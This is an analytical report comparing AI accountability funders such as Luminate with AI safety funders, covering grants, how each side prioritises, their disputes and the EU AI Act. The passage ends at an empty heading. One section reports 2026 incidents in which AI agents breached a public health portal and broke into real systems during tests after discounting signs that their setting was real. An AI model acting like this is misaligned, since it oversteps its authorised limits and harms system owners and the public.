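# Luminate and the divide between AI accountability funders and AI safety funders

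## Luminate and the foundations on each side

Luminate is a foundation that funds campaigns, lawsuits, research and policy work to hold technology companies to account. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Pam Omidyar set it up in 2018. It belongs to a loose group of foundations, including Omidyar Network, Open Society, Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, that fund work on how artificial intelligence affects people's rights, democracy, jobs and the concentration of corporate power. They can fairly be called "accountability funders" because they all aim to make companies and governments answer for the systems they build and use.

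A second group of donors, the safety funders, gives mainly to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Their concerns include AI helping someone start an epidemic and AI systems escaping human control. The worst cases are existential risks, meaning they could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

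Many people in this second group came to AI through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. Some are also longtermists, who believe that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in present decisions. But a donor can fund AI safety without being a longtermist. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) bases its appeal to other donors on how current models behave and what experts expect within about a decade.

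The two groups disagree about which harms their money should address first. They also differ in how much money they have, how they distribute it, and how easily outsiders can trace it.

### From governance grants to Big Tech

Luminate began as Governance & Citizen Engagement, a programme that ran for more than a decade at Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm Pierre Omidyar founded in 2004. According to Government Technology's *New Global Civic Tech Group Emerges from Omidyar Network*, the programme put roughly $320 million into 240 groups in 18 countries. In October 2018 the team relaunched as Luminate. Its four subjects were civic empowerment, data and digital rights, transparency, and independent media, and AI was not among them. Stacy Donohue, a managing director, said independence would let the group move faster and take stronger public positions.

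The first big revision was a strategy for 2022 to 2027, which Stephen King, the founding chief executive, announced after nine months of consultation. King's *Ensuring everyone can help shape society* put new weight on "the continuing concentration of power in the hands of a few" and divided the work into two themes. "Participation & Dissent" meant getting underrepresented groups a say in public decisions and protecting the activists and journalists who challenge the powerful. "Information Ecosystems" meant more accurate and independent public information, and pressure on the platforms that spread falsehood and hate. The regional teams would work in nine countries across Africa, Asia and Latin America, while Luminate wound down its country programmes in the United States and Europe and most of its work on financial transparency.

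Luminate continued to work in Europe through a unit King also announced, Luminate Strategic Initiatives, which combined grants with Luminate's own campaigns, advocacy and litigation. Luminate said the unit works mainly in Europe because the rules that constrain Big Tech are strongest there. The unit first focused on social media business models: tracking, targeting, and algorithms that promote harmful content. It took up AI later, notably with a briefing around the UK's 2023 AI safety summit.

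Luminate then narrowed the focus of the whole foundation, announcing in its *Notícias e blog* that by 2026 all its work would challenge the harms and "outsized power" of Big Tech, social platforms and AI companies. This replaced a strategy meant to run until 2027. The change of leadership fits this shift. Melanie Hui, who succeeded King on 1 January 2025, had led Luminate's work in Asia and, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Luminate, a philanthropic organization, has announced that Melanie Hui will take over*, a global strategy review.

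The priorities that followed still include no separate AI programme. Luminate's *About us*, as reproduced in an unofficial copy of its site, lists five priorities: sustainable technology, data and privacy, a healthy public square, the workers behind digital products, and digital markets. AI comes up within these, through its energy use or the employment of data labellers. A safety funder divides the subject very differently, starting from what the models themselves might do.

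### How much Luminate gives

Luminate's homepage, *A better digital age is possible*, lists $370 million in funding since 2018 to more than 500 partners, 252 of them current. These figures need some caution because they come from the same unofficial copy. APC, a digital rights network that Luminate supports, reports an older and larger total of $414 million to 348 organisations. That total probably includes the Omidyar Network years, since $320 million had gone out before Luminate's launch.

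The accounts are more reliable, though they cover only part of the organisation. Luminate Foundation's *Financial Statements*, the audited accounts of the American grant-making body, show that grants awarded fell from $35.0 million in 2022 to $19.6 million in 2023. This overstates the fall in spending, because the foundation records the full value of an unconditional multi-year grant in the year the agreement takes effect. Cash payments fell more gradually, from $34.3 million in 2022 to $28.5 million in 2023 and $22.5 million in 2024, according to figures from US tax filings in Grantable's *Luminate Foundation Inc*. The number of grants fell from 153 to 126 to 91 over the same years.

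The American foundation has no large endowment and depends on gifts from the Pierre M. Omidyar Trust, which gave it $35.2 million in securities in 2022 and nothing in 2023. In 2024 its only income was $0.9 million from investments. Its assets fell from $59.7 million at the end of 2022 to $11.0 million at the end of 2024.

This may mean that Luminate is running down, but the Omidyars may instead send money through other channels. Luminate Strategic Initiatives' *Audited Report and Financial Statements* (2024) names five related Luminate entities in Britain and the United States, three of which can make grants to the British charity. The charity is tiny so far and spent $38,590 in 2024. The headline total of $370 million over eight years averages about $46 million a year, more than the American foundation paid out in any year from 2022 to 2024. Either giving was much higher in the early years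 or other entities also gave a good deal.

Only a modest part of the money is labelled as AI funding. Kindora's *Luminate Foundation Inc* lists fifty recent grants with their purposes, though it dates to 2025 the giving that Grantable dates to 2024. Five of the fifty grants mention AI. They total about $2.5 million and include $650,000 for the Mexican digital rights group R3D and $500,000 for CalMatters, a Californian newsroom, towards a consortium for reporting on AI. The largest grant on the list, $1 million, supports Black feminist movements. This count surely understates Luminate's AI work, because many of the grants are core funding, which covers an organisation's general running costs and isn't tied to one project. Access Now and Privacy International, for example, each received $450,000 in core funding, which they can spend on AI or on something else.

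### Three organisations, one pair of founders

Newspapers and grantees often confuse Luminate with its sister organizations. Omidyar Network still exists, has its own technology strategy, and speaks mostly to an American audience. Michele Jawando became its chief executive in 2026. Her predecessor, Mike Kubzansky, conceded in Broadband Breakfast's *New CEO at Omidyar Network, Which Seeks to Loosen Silicon Valley's Grip* that big technology companies will always outspend philanthropy.

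The AI Collaborative is younger and has a narrower focus. According to The Omidyar Group's *Initiatives & Grants*, it aims to help regulate AI on democratic principles and to give the public a voice in that regulation. Martin Tisné, a former vice president of Luminate, became its chief executive in November 2023, according to his biography from the French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques. He remained a trustee of Luminate's British charity until March 2024, so confusing the two organizations is understandable. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation to support public*, described the AI Collaborative as part of Omidyar Network, but the Omidyar Group, the umbrella for the couple's giving, lists it separately.

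When an AI initiative is said to be funded by "Omidyar money", the money has usually come from Omidyar Network or the AI Collaborative, and Luminate may have had no part in it.

### What the accountability funders promised together

The first joint commitment, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, dates from 2017, before Luminate existed. Fortune (2017) put the fund at $27 million. In *Martin Tisné Discusses Recently Launched Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund*, Tisné named the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network and LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman as its backers. Luminate now lists the fund among its past grantees in *Alumni*, which also covers the Omidyar Network years.

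In November 2023, ten foundations pledged more than $200 million alongside a speech by US Vice President Kamala Harris. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) lists them as Packard, Democracy Fund, Ford, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Open Society and Wallace Global Fund. Luminate was not among them. It is unclear how much of the money was new, since the foundations illustrated the pledge with work they already supported. In a statement, Jawando spoke of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms", so the signatories did not present themselves as indifferent to the safety funders' concerns.

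Current AI, which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, gets part of its money from governments and companies. It began with $400 million and hopes to reach $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership to promote public interest* (2025) lists the core partners as the AI Collaborative, the French government, Google, Salesforce, and the MacArthur, McGovern and Ford foundations. Neither Luminate nor Open Society is on the list. Accountability is only one of Current AI's three areas of work, alongside public datasets and open-source tools, and Google is a core partner, so it would be a stretch to count the whole $400 million as money for scrutinising the industry.

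In October 2025, ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, the largest commitment that foundations alone have made on the accountability side. Omidyar Network and MacArthur co-chair it. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Humanity AI* also names Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina and Kapor among the founders, and Mellon is another. Kubzansky credited Jawando with bringing in Doris Duke and Lumina, which had previously done less work on AI.

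Several foundations pay part of the money into a pooled fund, whose staff make grants on behalf of them all. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors runs the fund, according to Digital Watch's *Humanity AI launches $500M initiative to build a people-centred future*. The partners give the rest directly, which Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes as new investment across their own "respective grantmaking portfolios".

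The coalition began making grants in 2026. The first announcement, in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants to Shape*, totalled more than $18 million. Nine organisations received $500,000 each, according to Causeartist. They include the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two well-known critics of how companies and governments use AI. Another $3 million went to a civic education programme that begins in public libraries. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings AI companies and civil society groups together, announced its own $500,000 grant in May. In September, the coalition opened a $10 million call for applications, according to TechRepublic's *Humanity AI Opens $10M Grant Call as $500M Push Takes Aim at* (2026). The announced grants and the call make up about 6 per cent of the $500 million, excluding anything the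 partners have given on their own.

Luminate did not join the 2023 pledge or Current AI, but the Omidyars already had another of their organisations in each, so its absence is probably weak evidence of how interested it is in AI. Luminate joins other foundations elsewhere, for instance with a $1 million grant to the European AI & Society Fund.

These foundations also have many other priorities to fund. Ford's $18 billion endowment is far larger than any other sum mentioned so far. But Pollard (2026), in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more*, reported in October that Ford will put more of its spending into the basic machinery of democracy. Its seven new programmes range from democratic governance to racial justice. One covers trustworthy information, but none has AI in its name.

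### The safety funders

Coefficient Giving's dominant source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures together supply "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety. It also advises more than twenty individual donors who give significant amounts to the field. Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advise donors too, and run their own funds. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another long-standing donor.

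Coefficient Giving funds different kinds of work from Luminate, and sorts its AI grants under three headings. "Visibility" covers ways of knowing what AI systems can do, such as Cybench, a test of hacking ability that developers and government institutes run on new models, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on the growth of the industry. "Safeguards" includes Redwood Research, which designs controls meant to work even if a model tries to get around them, and policy work at the think tank RAND on protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. "Capacity" covers fellowships, scholarships, and courses by BlueDot Impact that have trained over 4,500 professionals. The examples include no newsrooms and no litigation against technology companies.

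The two sides also organise their giving differently. Accountability funders have relied on coalitions and pooled funds, while Coefficient Giving prefers to advise donors who then give under their own names. It argues that a policy group's funding sources affect how others view the group, so a right-of-centre organisation benefits from right-of-centre donors and a European one from European donors. Many of its grantees also want any single funder to supply less than half their budget. If a group keeps to that limit, each new dollar from another donor lets it accept roughly one more from Good Ventures.

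In its appeal, Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropic funding to limit climate change, which came to between $9 billion and $15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. This rough figure relies on an estimate from an organisation that was making the case for more money, and it covers many donors. The appeal doesn't give an annual total for Coefficient Giving's own AI grants.

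### Comparing the money

The table keeps promises apart from money that has gone out.

| Funder or commitment | Side | Promised | Granted or paid | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminate's US foundation, all subjects | Accountability | – | $34.3m; $28.5m; $22.5m | 2022; 2023; 2024 |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | Accountability | $27m | – | Launched 2017 |
| Ten-foundation pledge | Accountability | Over $200m | No separate total | From November 2023 |
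| Current AI, with government and company money | Mostly outside both | $400m at launch; $2.5bn goal | – | From February 2025 |
| Humanity AI | Accountability | $500m | Over $18m announced, plus a $10m call | Five years from 2025; grants in 2026 |
| All philanthropic AI safety funding, implied by Coefficient Giving's estimate | Safety | – | Roughly $450m–$750m | 2024 |

The accountability pledges add up to more than a billion dollars, but that total is close to meaningless. Ford and MacArthur took part in the 2023 pledge, in Current AI and in Humanity AI, and the announcements don't rule out double counting of grants. The funding categories don't match either. A Luminate grant to a Kenyan group that works on online abuse may or may not be AI funding, and a Coefficient Giving grant for cybersecurity tests would also fit in a national security budget.

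If the ten foundations spend evenly, Humanity AI comes to $100 million a year, well below the bottom of the implied range for safety funding in 2024. That suggests the safety side had more money labelled for AI, at least before Humanity AI began. The comparison doesn't show how much each side spends in total, because none of these sources includes a total for what the accountability foundations give to AI work outside their joint pledges. Much of the safety side's money pays for technical research and training, so the gap in funding for political advocacy could be much smaller, or the accountability side could even spend more.

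### Money from AI companies

Money from the AI companies themselves may soon make these comparisons out of date. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held a stake then worth about $130 billion in the company. The foundation would begin by committing $25 billion, fifty times the size of Humanity AI, to health research and to what OpenAI called AI resilience, meaning protection against AI's risks. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match.

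The Anthropic donors will choose their own causes, and a pledge of shares is not yet a grant. But many of the company's people came from circles close to effective altruism, so safety groups seem more likely than accountability groups to benefit. If the source of a group's funds affects how others receive it, as Coefficient Giving argues about policy work, any organisation that scrutinises AI companies, whether over discrimination or loss of control, faces an awkward choice about whether to accept money from an AI company's shares.

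## The dispute over which AI harms to fund first

Safety funders mostly choose which problems to fund first by comparing how much good a dollar might do. Accountability funders mostly start from rights that a company or government is already violating, and from who has the power to stop it. The two sides also disagree about what AI will be able to do, but these methods would lead to different grants even if they agreed.

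### How each side chooses

Coefficient Giving judges causes on three criteria, explained in *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025). Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from other donors, businesses and governments. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about a hundred times as much research money, so tuberculosis is more neglected. Tractability is whether more money could achieve much. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has put more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, because it found tractability hard to predict.

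Advanced AI does well on this test because a catastrophe could affect everyone and, as Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, very few people were thinking deeply about the risk in 2015. Nobody knew whether grants would help, but Berger is willing to fund work that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. This is reasoning by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

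AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin and Zurich, argues for a different starting point. In the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) describe their approach as rights-first, participatory and evidence-led. They look for imbalances of power between companies, governments and affected communities. AlgorithmWatch investigates data centres, the working conditions of people who train AI, and discrimination by algorithms. It also develops tools for fundamental rights impact assessments, which check how a system may affect people's rights. Luminate's earlier "Participation & Dissent" theme had a similar starting point.

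The argument for starting with people whose rights have already been violated is that they are owed redress. A tax office that wrongly accuses a family of fraud, for example, should make amends whether or not the same money could do more good elsewhere. But more rights are violated than any foundation can defend, and this approach has no common scale for choosing between, say, data labellers in Kenya and benefit claimants in Europe. Listening to the people affected helps, but it favours those who are already organised, and people whom AI has not yet harmed have no complaint to bring.

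*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) connects the two approaches to different values. The safety camp leans utilitarian and tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics camp gives priority to those who are worst off. The paper also identifies a factual disagreement that may matter more. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build AI agents they can't control, while many in the ethics camp think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future.

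### One grant and one lawsuit

An example shows how much depends on that factual disagreement. If a $10 million grant cuts the risk of human extinction by one in a million, the expected number of lives saved is the world's 8 billion people divided by a million, or 8,000. If the grant cuts the risk by only one in a hundred million, the number is 80. Apart from the world's population, these figures are illustrative.

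| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 4 million | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $125,000 |

The middle row is a useful benchmark because Berger estimates that well-studied global health programmes save a life for around $5,000. In the top row, the AI grant is four times as cost-effective as those programmes, and in the bottom row it is one twenty-fifth as cost-effective. The calculation does not count future generations.

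The cut in risk is the product of two guesses, the size of the risk and the share of it that the grant removes. Suppose the grant removes one ten-thousandth of the extinction risk from AI. If that risk is 1 per cent, the cut is one in a million, but if it is 0.01 per cent, the cut is one in a hundred million. Two people who agree on the share a grant removes can therefore differ a hundredfold in their estimates of its value.

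The other guess, the share of the risk that the grant removes, is just as hard to check. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that funders have little feedback to learn from, because an extinction happens once or not at all. It can even be unclear whether a grant lowers or raises the risk. Some people in the safety field think Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 raised it by speeding up AI development. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money anyway, and that the grant may have bought some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety.

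Suppose a welfare algorithm wrongly accuses 10,000 families of fraud, and a $1 million lawsuit has an even chance of winning each family $30,000. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down a government in 2021, was a real case of this kind. The expected compensation is $150 million, so a funder who relies on numbers has no reason to dismiss the suit, but it would score close to zero if measured in lives saved. The compensation figure also omits much of what the families want from a court, such as a finding that the state wronged them and a precedent that protects future claimants.

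The grant's 8,000 lives are also an expected value. The grant has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all 8 billion people and otherwise saves nobody. A donor may reasonably prefer a 50% chance of helping 10,000 identifiable families. But an appeal to rights doesn't settle the choice in favour of the lawsuit, since killing 8 billion people would violate their rights too. Someone who thinks in terms of rights still has to decide how much to spend on preventing an unlikely violation on that scale.

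### AlgorithmWatch's critique and the replies

Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to how effective altruists and longtermists reason about those risks and to the resources that reasoning attracts.

Loi and colleagues begin with technological determinism. They argue that once people assume artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities) is coming, they debate how to align it with human values, and no longer which systems a society wants and on what terms. This fairly describes anyone who plans to build a superintelligence and let it solve our other problems, but it fits much less well the part of the safety movement that wants to stop advanced AI development. Campos and Schiff describe a growing group that demands a moratorium on advanced AI, and there would be little point in demanding one if the outcome were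 inevitable. Loi and colleagues cite an article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of pessimistic determinism, although its title calls for shutting AI development down.

Their second complaint, false precision, is stronger. If you multiply even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by practically endless future generations, the result outweighs any present harm. Yet the 1 per cent comes from expert opinion, not from observed frequencies like those of repeated coin tosses. Loi and colleagues add that such calculations may neglect risks with complicated causes. For instance, human rights violations could erode democracy and leave societies unable to cooperate against a later threat. They admit that showing the calculations have this bias would take empirical research.

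In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in reply that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price applies this to AI by counting the eight billion people alive now, so the argument doesn't depend on counting future generations. Rough probabilities are normal in risk management. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Neither figure came from large trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

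Price also answers the worry, known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could demand anything by describing a big enough disaster, however unlikely. Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny. In one survey, machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent to outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence.

Price's argument is a convincing reason to take the risk seriously, but a much weaker guide to dividing a budget. A grantmaker has to estimate how far a particular grant would reduce the risk, and expert opinions about extinction are of little help with that. But Loi and colleagues go too far when they treat objective frequencies as the ideal for expected utility theory. A standard version of the theory, set out by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, uses personal degrees of belief.

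The third charge is that the mathematics only looks neutral. Everyone opposes extinction, but a method that adds up benefits gives little weight to dignity, justice or rights, which are hard to add up. Berger's account of how Coefficient Giving divides its money partly answers this. The funder doesn't convert everything into one unit, because most ways of doing so would send the whole budget to a single cause. It splits the budget between worldviews, a judgement it never expects to settle, so trillions of possible future people don't outweigh everything else. But the goods Berger weighs are human lives, animal suffering and the survival of humanity. Rights aren't a separate category, so a milder form of the criticism still applies.

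Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because it threatens their profits only if AI becomes uncontrollable, when nobody would care about profits. They say companies can pay for safety research and look responsible while avoiding questions about surveillance or labour. Bristow and colleagues also argue that talk of extinction helps companies, because it makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits.

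It is less clear whether warnings about AI help the companies with regulation. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that rules aimed at the most capable models would impose extra costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and give smaller developers an advantage. The computer scientist Deborah Raji expected the opposite, because she thought only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger would depend on the details of the rules. A warning could still be true even if it benefited the companies.

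### Ties between safety money and AI companies

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), an investigation for Politico, is the best-known version of the charge that safety donors are too close to the industry. Many of the connections it describes are documented. Besides the grant to OpenAI, there was a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, which Dustin Moskovitz had joined. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

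Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said such fellows had a conflict of interest in helping to write AI laws. Levine replied that the idea of a financial motive was "misguided". The money for OpenAI was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Under that promise he would not profit personally, but his philanthropy would still have more to give if Anthropic did well.

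Horizon said it didn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. But Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing ideological diversity.

There is less evidence that these ties changed policy in the companies' favour. Critics focused on licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it because it looked like "picking winners", even though Anthropic had especially close ties to Open Philanthropy and was supposed to benefit from the policy. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, wrote of influence wielded "covertly", which is too strong for a programme that listed its fellows' placements on its own website. David Skaggs, a former congressman, made the better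 complaint that there should be full disclosure of who backed the fellows.

Campos and Schiff raise the subtler problem that friendships with people in AI companies may discourage funders from paying for work those companies would find hostile. This influence is hard to detect because there is no record of the grants a funder never makes. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, called the companies' safety precautions inadequate and said that groups Open Philanthropy had supported often promoted policies that nearly all the leading developers opposed. This is some evidence against capture, though it comes from an interested party. Accountability funders also depend on technology money, since the Omidyars' fortune came from eBay, but eBay isn't racing to build advanced AI.

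### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of the safety side believe that warnings about extinction draw attention away from discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. The best direct test of this belief is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

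Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms, and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated various outcomes on measures that included how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

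The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This suggested that existential warnings distract from immediate harms, but the result just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

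The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening article makes readers stop caring about bias. They can't show what happens in a foundation or a ministry, because a person can easily worry about two things at once, while a grant or an hour of a minister's time can go to only one. They also tested a handful of headlines, not years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might give AI "one shot" before moving on. If he is right, the order in which Congress takes up topics matters a great deal.

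Whether AI safety funding takes money from accountability work depends on where the safety money would otherwise have gone. Given how Coefficient Giving chooses causes, much of it would probably have gone to work on malaria, farm animals or pandemics rather than to lawsuits over welfare algorithms. But donors who care about AI in general and choose between the two camps could well be funding one at the other's expense.

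Safety campaigners may also have practical reasons to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Much of this argument took place when loss of control over AI was still mostly hypothetical. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

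Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not find that they had tried to conceal their actions.

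These events are hard to classify as either present or speculative harm. Safety funders have warned for a decade about agents that go beyond what their operators intended. A breach of a public health system's portal that the government hears about months later is a standard accountability problem. Groups that work on corporate disclosure and groups that work on controlling AI agents would both have good reason to investigate.

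The incidents make it harder to call loss of control imaginary, and someone who had put the risk at 0.01 per cent now has a reason to reconsider. They also give safety funders failures that researchers can study, which the funders had lacked. But they don't show that AI could kill everyone. Breaking into a computer system is very far from overpowering humanity, and in Anthropic's cases human error made the break-ins possible.

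### Shared concerns and joint work

The two sides agree on a good deal about AI companies. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving and runs a fund for catastrophic risks, argues for safety work in *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*. It warns that AI companies are racing ahead without enough caution, and that governments are short of resources and vulnerable to capture by big technology companies. Luminate could have written much the same, except for the discussion of catastrophic threats that follows. Bristow and colleagues find that both camps want strong regulation, think technology companies neglect their responsibilities, and worry that design flaws will be harder to reverse later.

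Personal history hinders cooperation. Campos and Schiff note that the safety movement has built closer relations with AI companies than with AI ethics researchers, who look like more natural allies. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and warned about advanced AI, some ethics researchers asked why he had not reacted similarly when Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, who had criticised large language models. Gebru wanted AI development to slow down but sharply criticised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, because it emphasised extinction.

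Loi and colleagues doubt that good will could resolve the dispute. They think genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermists assign overwhelming value to preventing unlikely extinctions, because their framework will always override present concerns. They are right about a strict longtermist who accepts whatever the expected-value calculation favors. But they are too pessimistic about a funder that divides its budget between worldviews, or one whose argument depends on people alive now.

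Price wants a single community to work on short-term and long-term risks, partly because regulators will have to deal with both. Bristow and colleagues suggest that institutions give different teams responsibility for different harms, and that the camps test their disagreements empirically where they can. They also cite existing joint efforts, including open letters that call for the EU AI Act to cover general-purpose AI and for legal protection of independent researchers who test AI systems. That protection would help researchers looking for racial bias as much as those checking whether a model can escape its controls. Funders could support it together without agreeing on the probability of extinction, though they would still have to decide separately whether to pay for the families' lawsuit.

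## What each side's money did in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, regulates AI mainly by how it is used. It bans a few uses, imposes duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and imposes few or none on most others. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then spent three years amending it while groups from both funding camps lobbied them.

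It is hard to prove that a grant changed a law. Comparing the Commission's proposal with the final Act is a useful check, because campaigners have a weak claim to credit for anything already in the proposal.

### Luminate's pooled fund in Brussels

Luminate sought to influence the Act mainly through the European AI Fund, a pooled fund it launched in September 2020 with Mozilla, Open Society and four other foundations. Swee Leng Harris of Luminate co-chaired the board with Mozilla's Mark Surman. The first call offered €1 million to help civil society groups influence AI policy, including consumer organisations, racial justice groups and labour unions that had never worked on AI.

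The fund later became the European AI & Society Fund. By March 2026 it had awarded €13.6 million in 27 countries, according to its *Standing up for safeguards* (2026).

Luminate's own European unit concentrated on social platforms, and Luminate's $1 million grant to the European AI & Society Fund came too late to affect the Act's original text. The fund's announcement, *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work*, describes the Act as already passed and presents the money as a way to make it work in practice. Luminate's earlier contributions could have mattered, but the fund pools its donors' money, so nobody can tell which foundation paid for which campaign.

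### What the rights campaigners won and lost

More than a hundred NGOs argued that the Commission's proposed bans and duties for high-risk AI systems didn't go far enough, according to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The table compares some of the campaigners' main demands with the proposal and the law.

| Demand | 2021 proposal | Final Act | What campaigners didn't get |
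|---|---|---|---|
| Ban live facial recognition in public | Banned for police, with exceptions | Article 5(1)(h): similar | Police can still use it to find missing people, stop terrorist attacks and locate suspects in serious crimes |
| Ban emotion recognition | No ban | Article 5(1)(f): banned at work and in education | Police and border agencies can use it |
| Ban predictive policing | No ban | Article 5(1)(d): banned where it predicts a person's crimes from profiling or personality alone | Predictions about places remain legal |
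| Require fundamental rights impact assessments | No | Article 27: required of public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Most companies are exempt |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Exempted military uses only | Article 2(3): exempts national security too | The whole demand |

The limit on live facial recognition is the campaigners' best-known victory but one of the weaker examples of their influence. Parliament voted for a full ban in 2023, but the governments insisted on exceptions, and the result is close to what the Commission first proposed. Campaigners may have kept the limit from being weakened. The evidence for their influence is stronger on emotion recognition, predictive policing and impact assessments, where Parliament added rules that campaigners had asked for. Even there, the evidence is mostly timing, and members of Parliament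 had their own reasons to want these rules.

In *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, the European AI & Society Fund credits its own grantees with standing up for protections against discrimination, social scoring and biometric surveillance. The Commission's list of bans already included social scoring, the rating of people's trustworthiness from their behaviour, but the final Act extends that ban to cover companies as well as public authorities.

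### Who paid the campaigners

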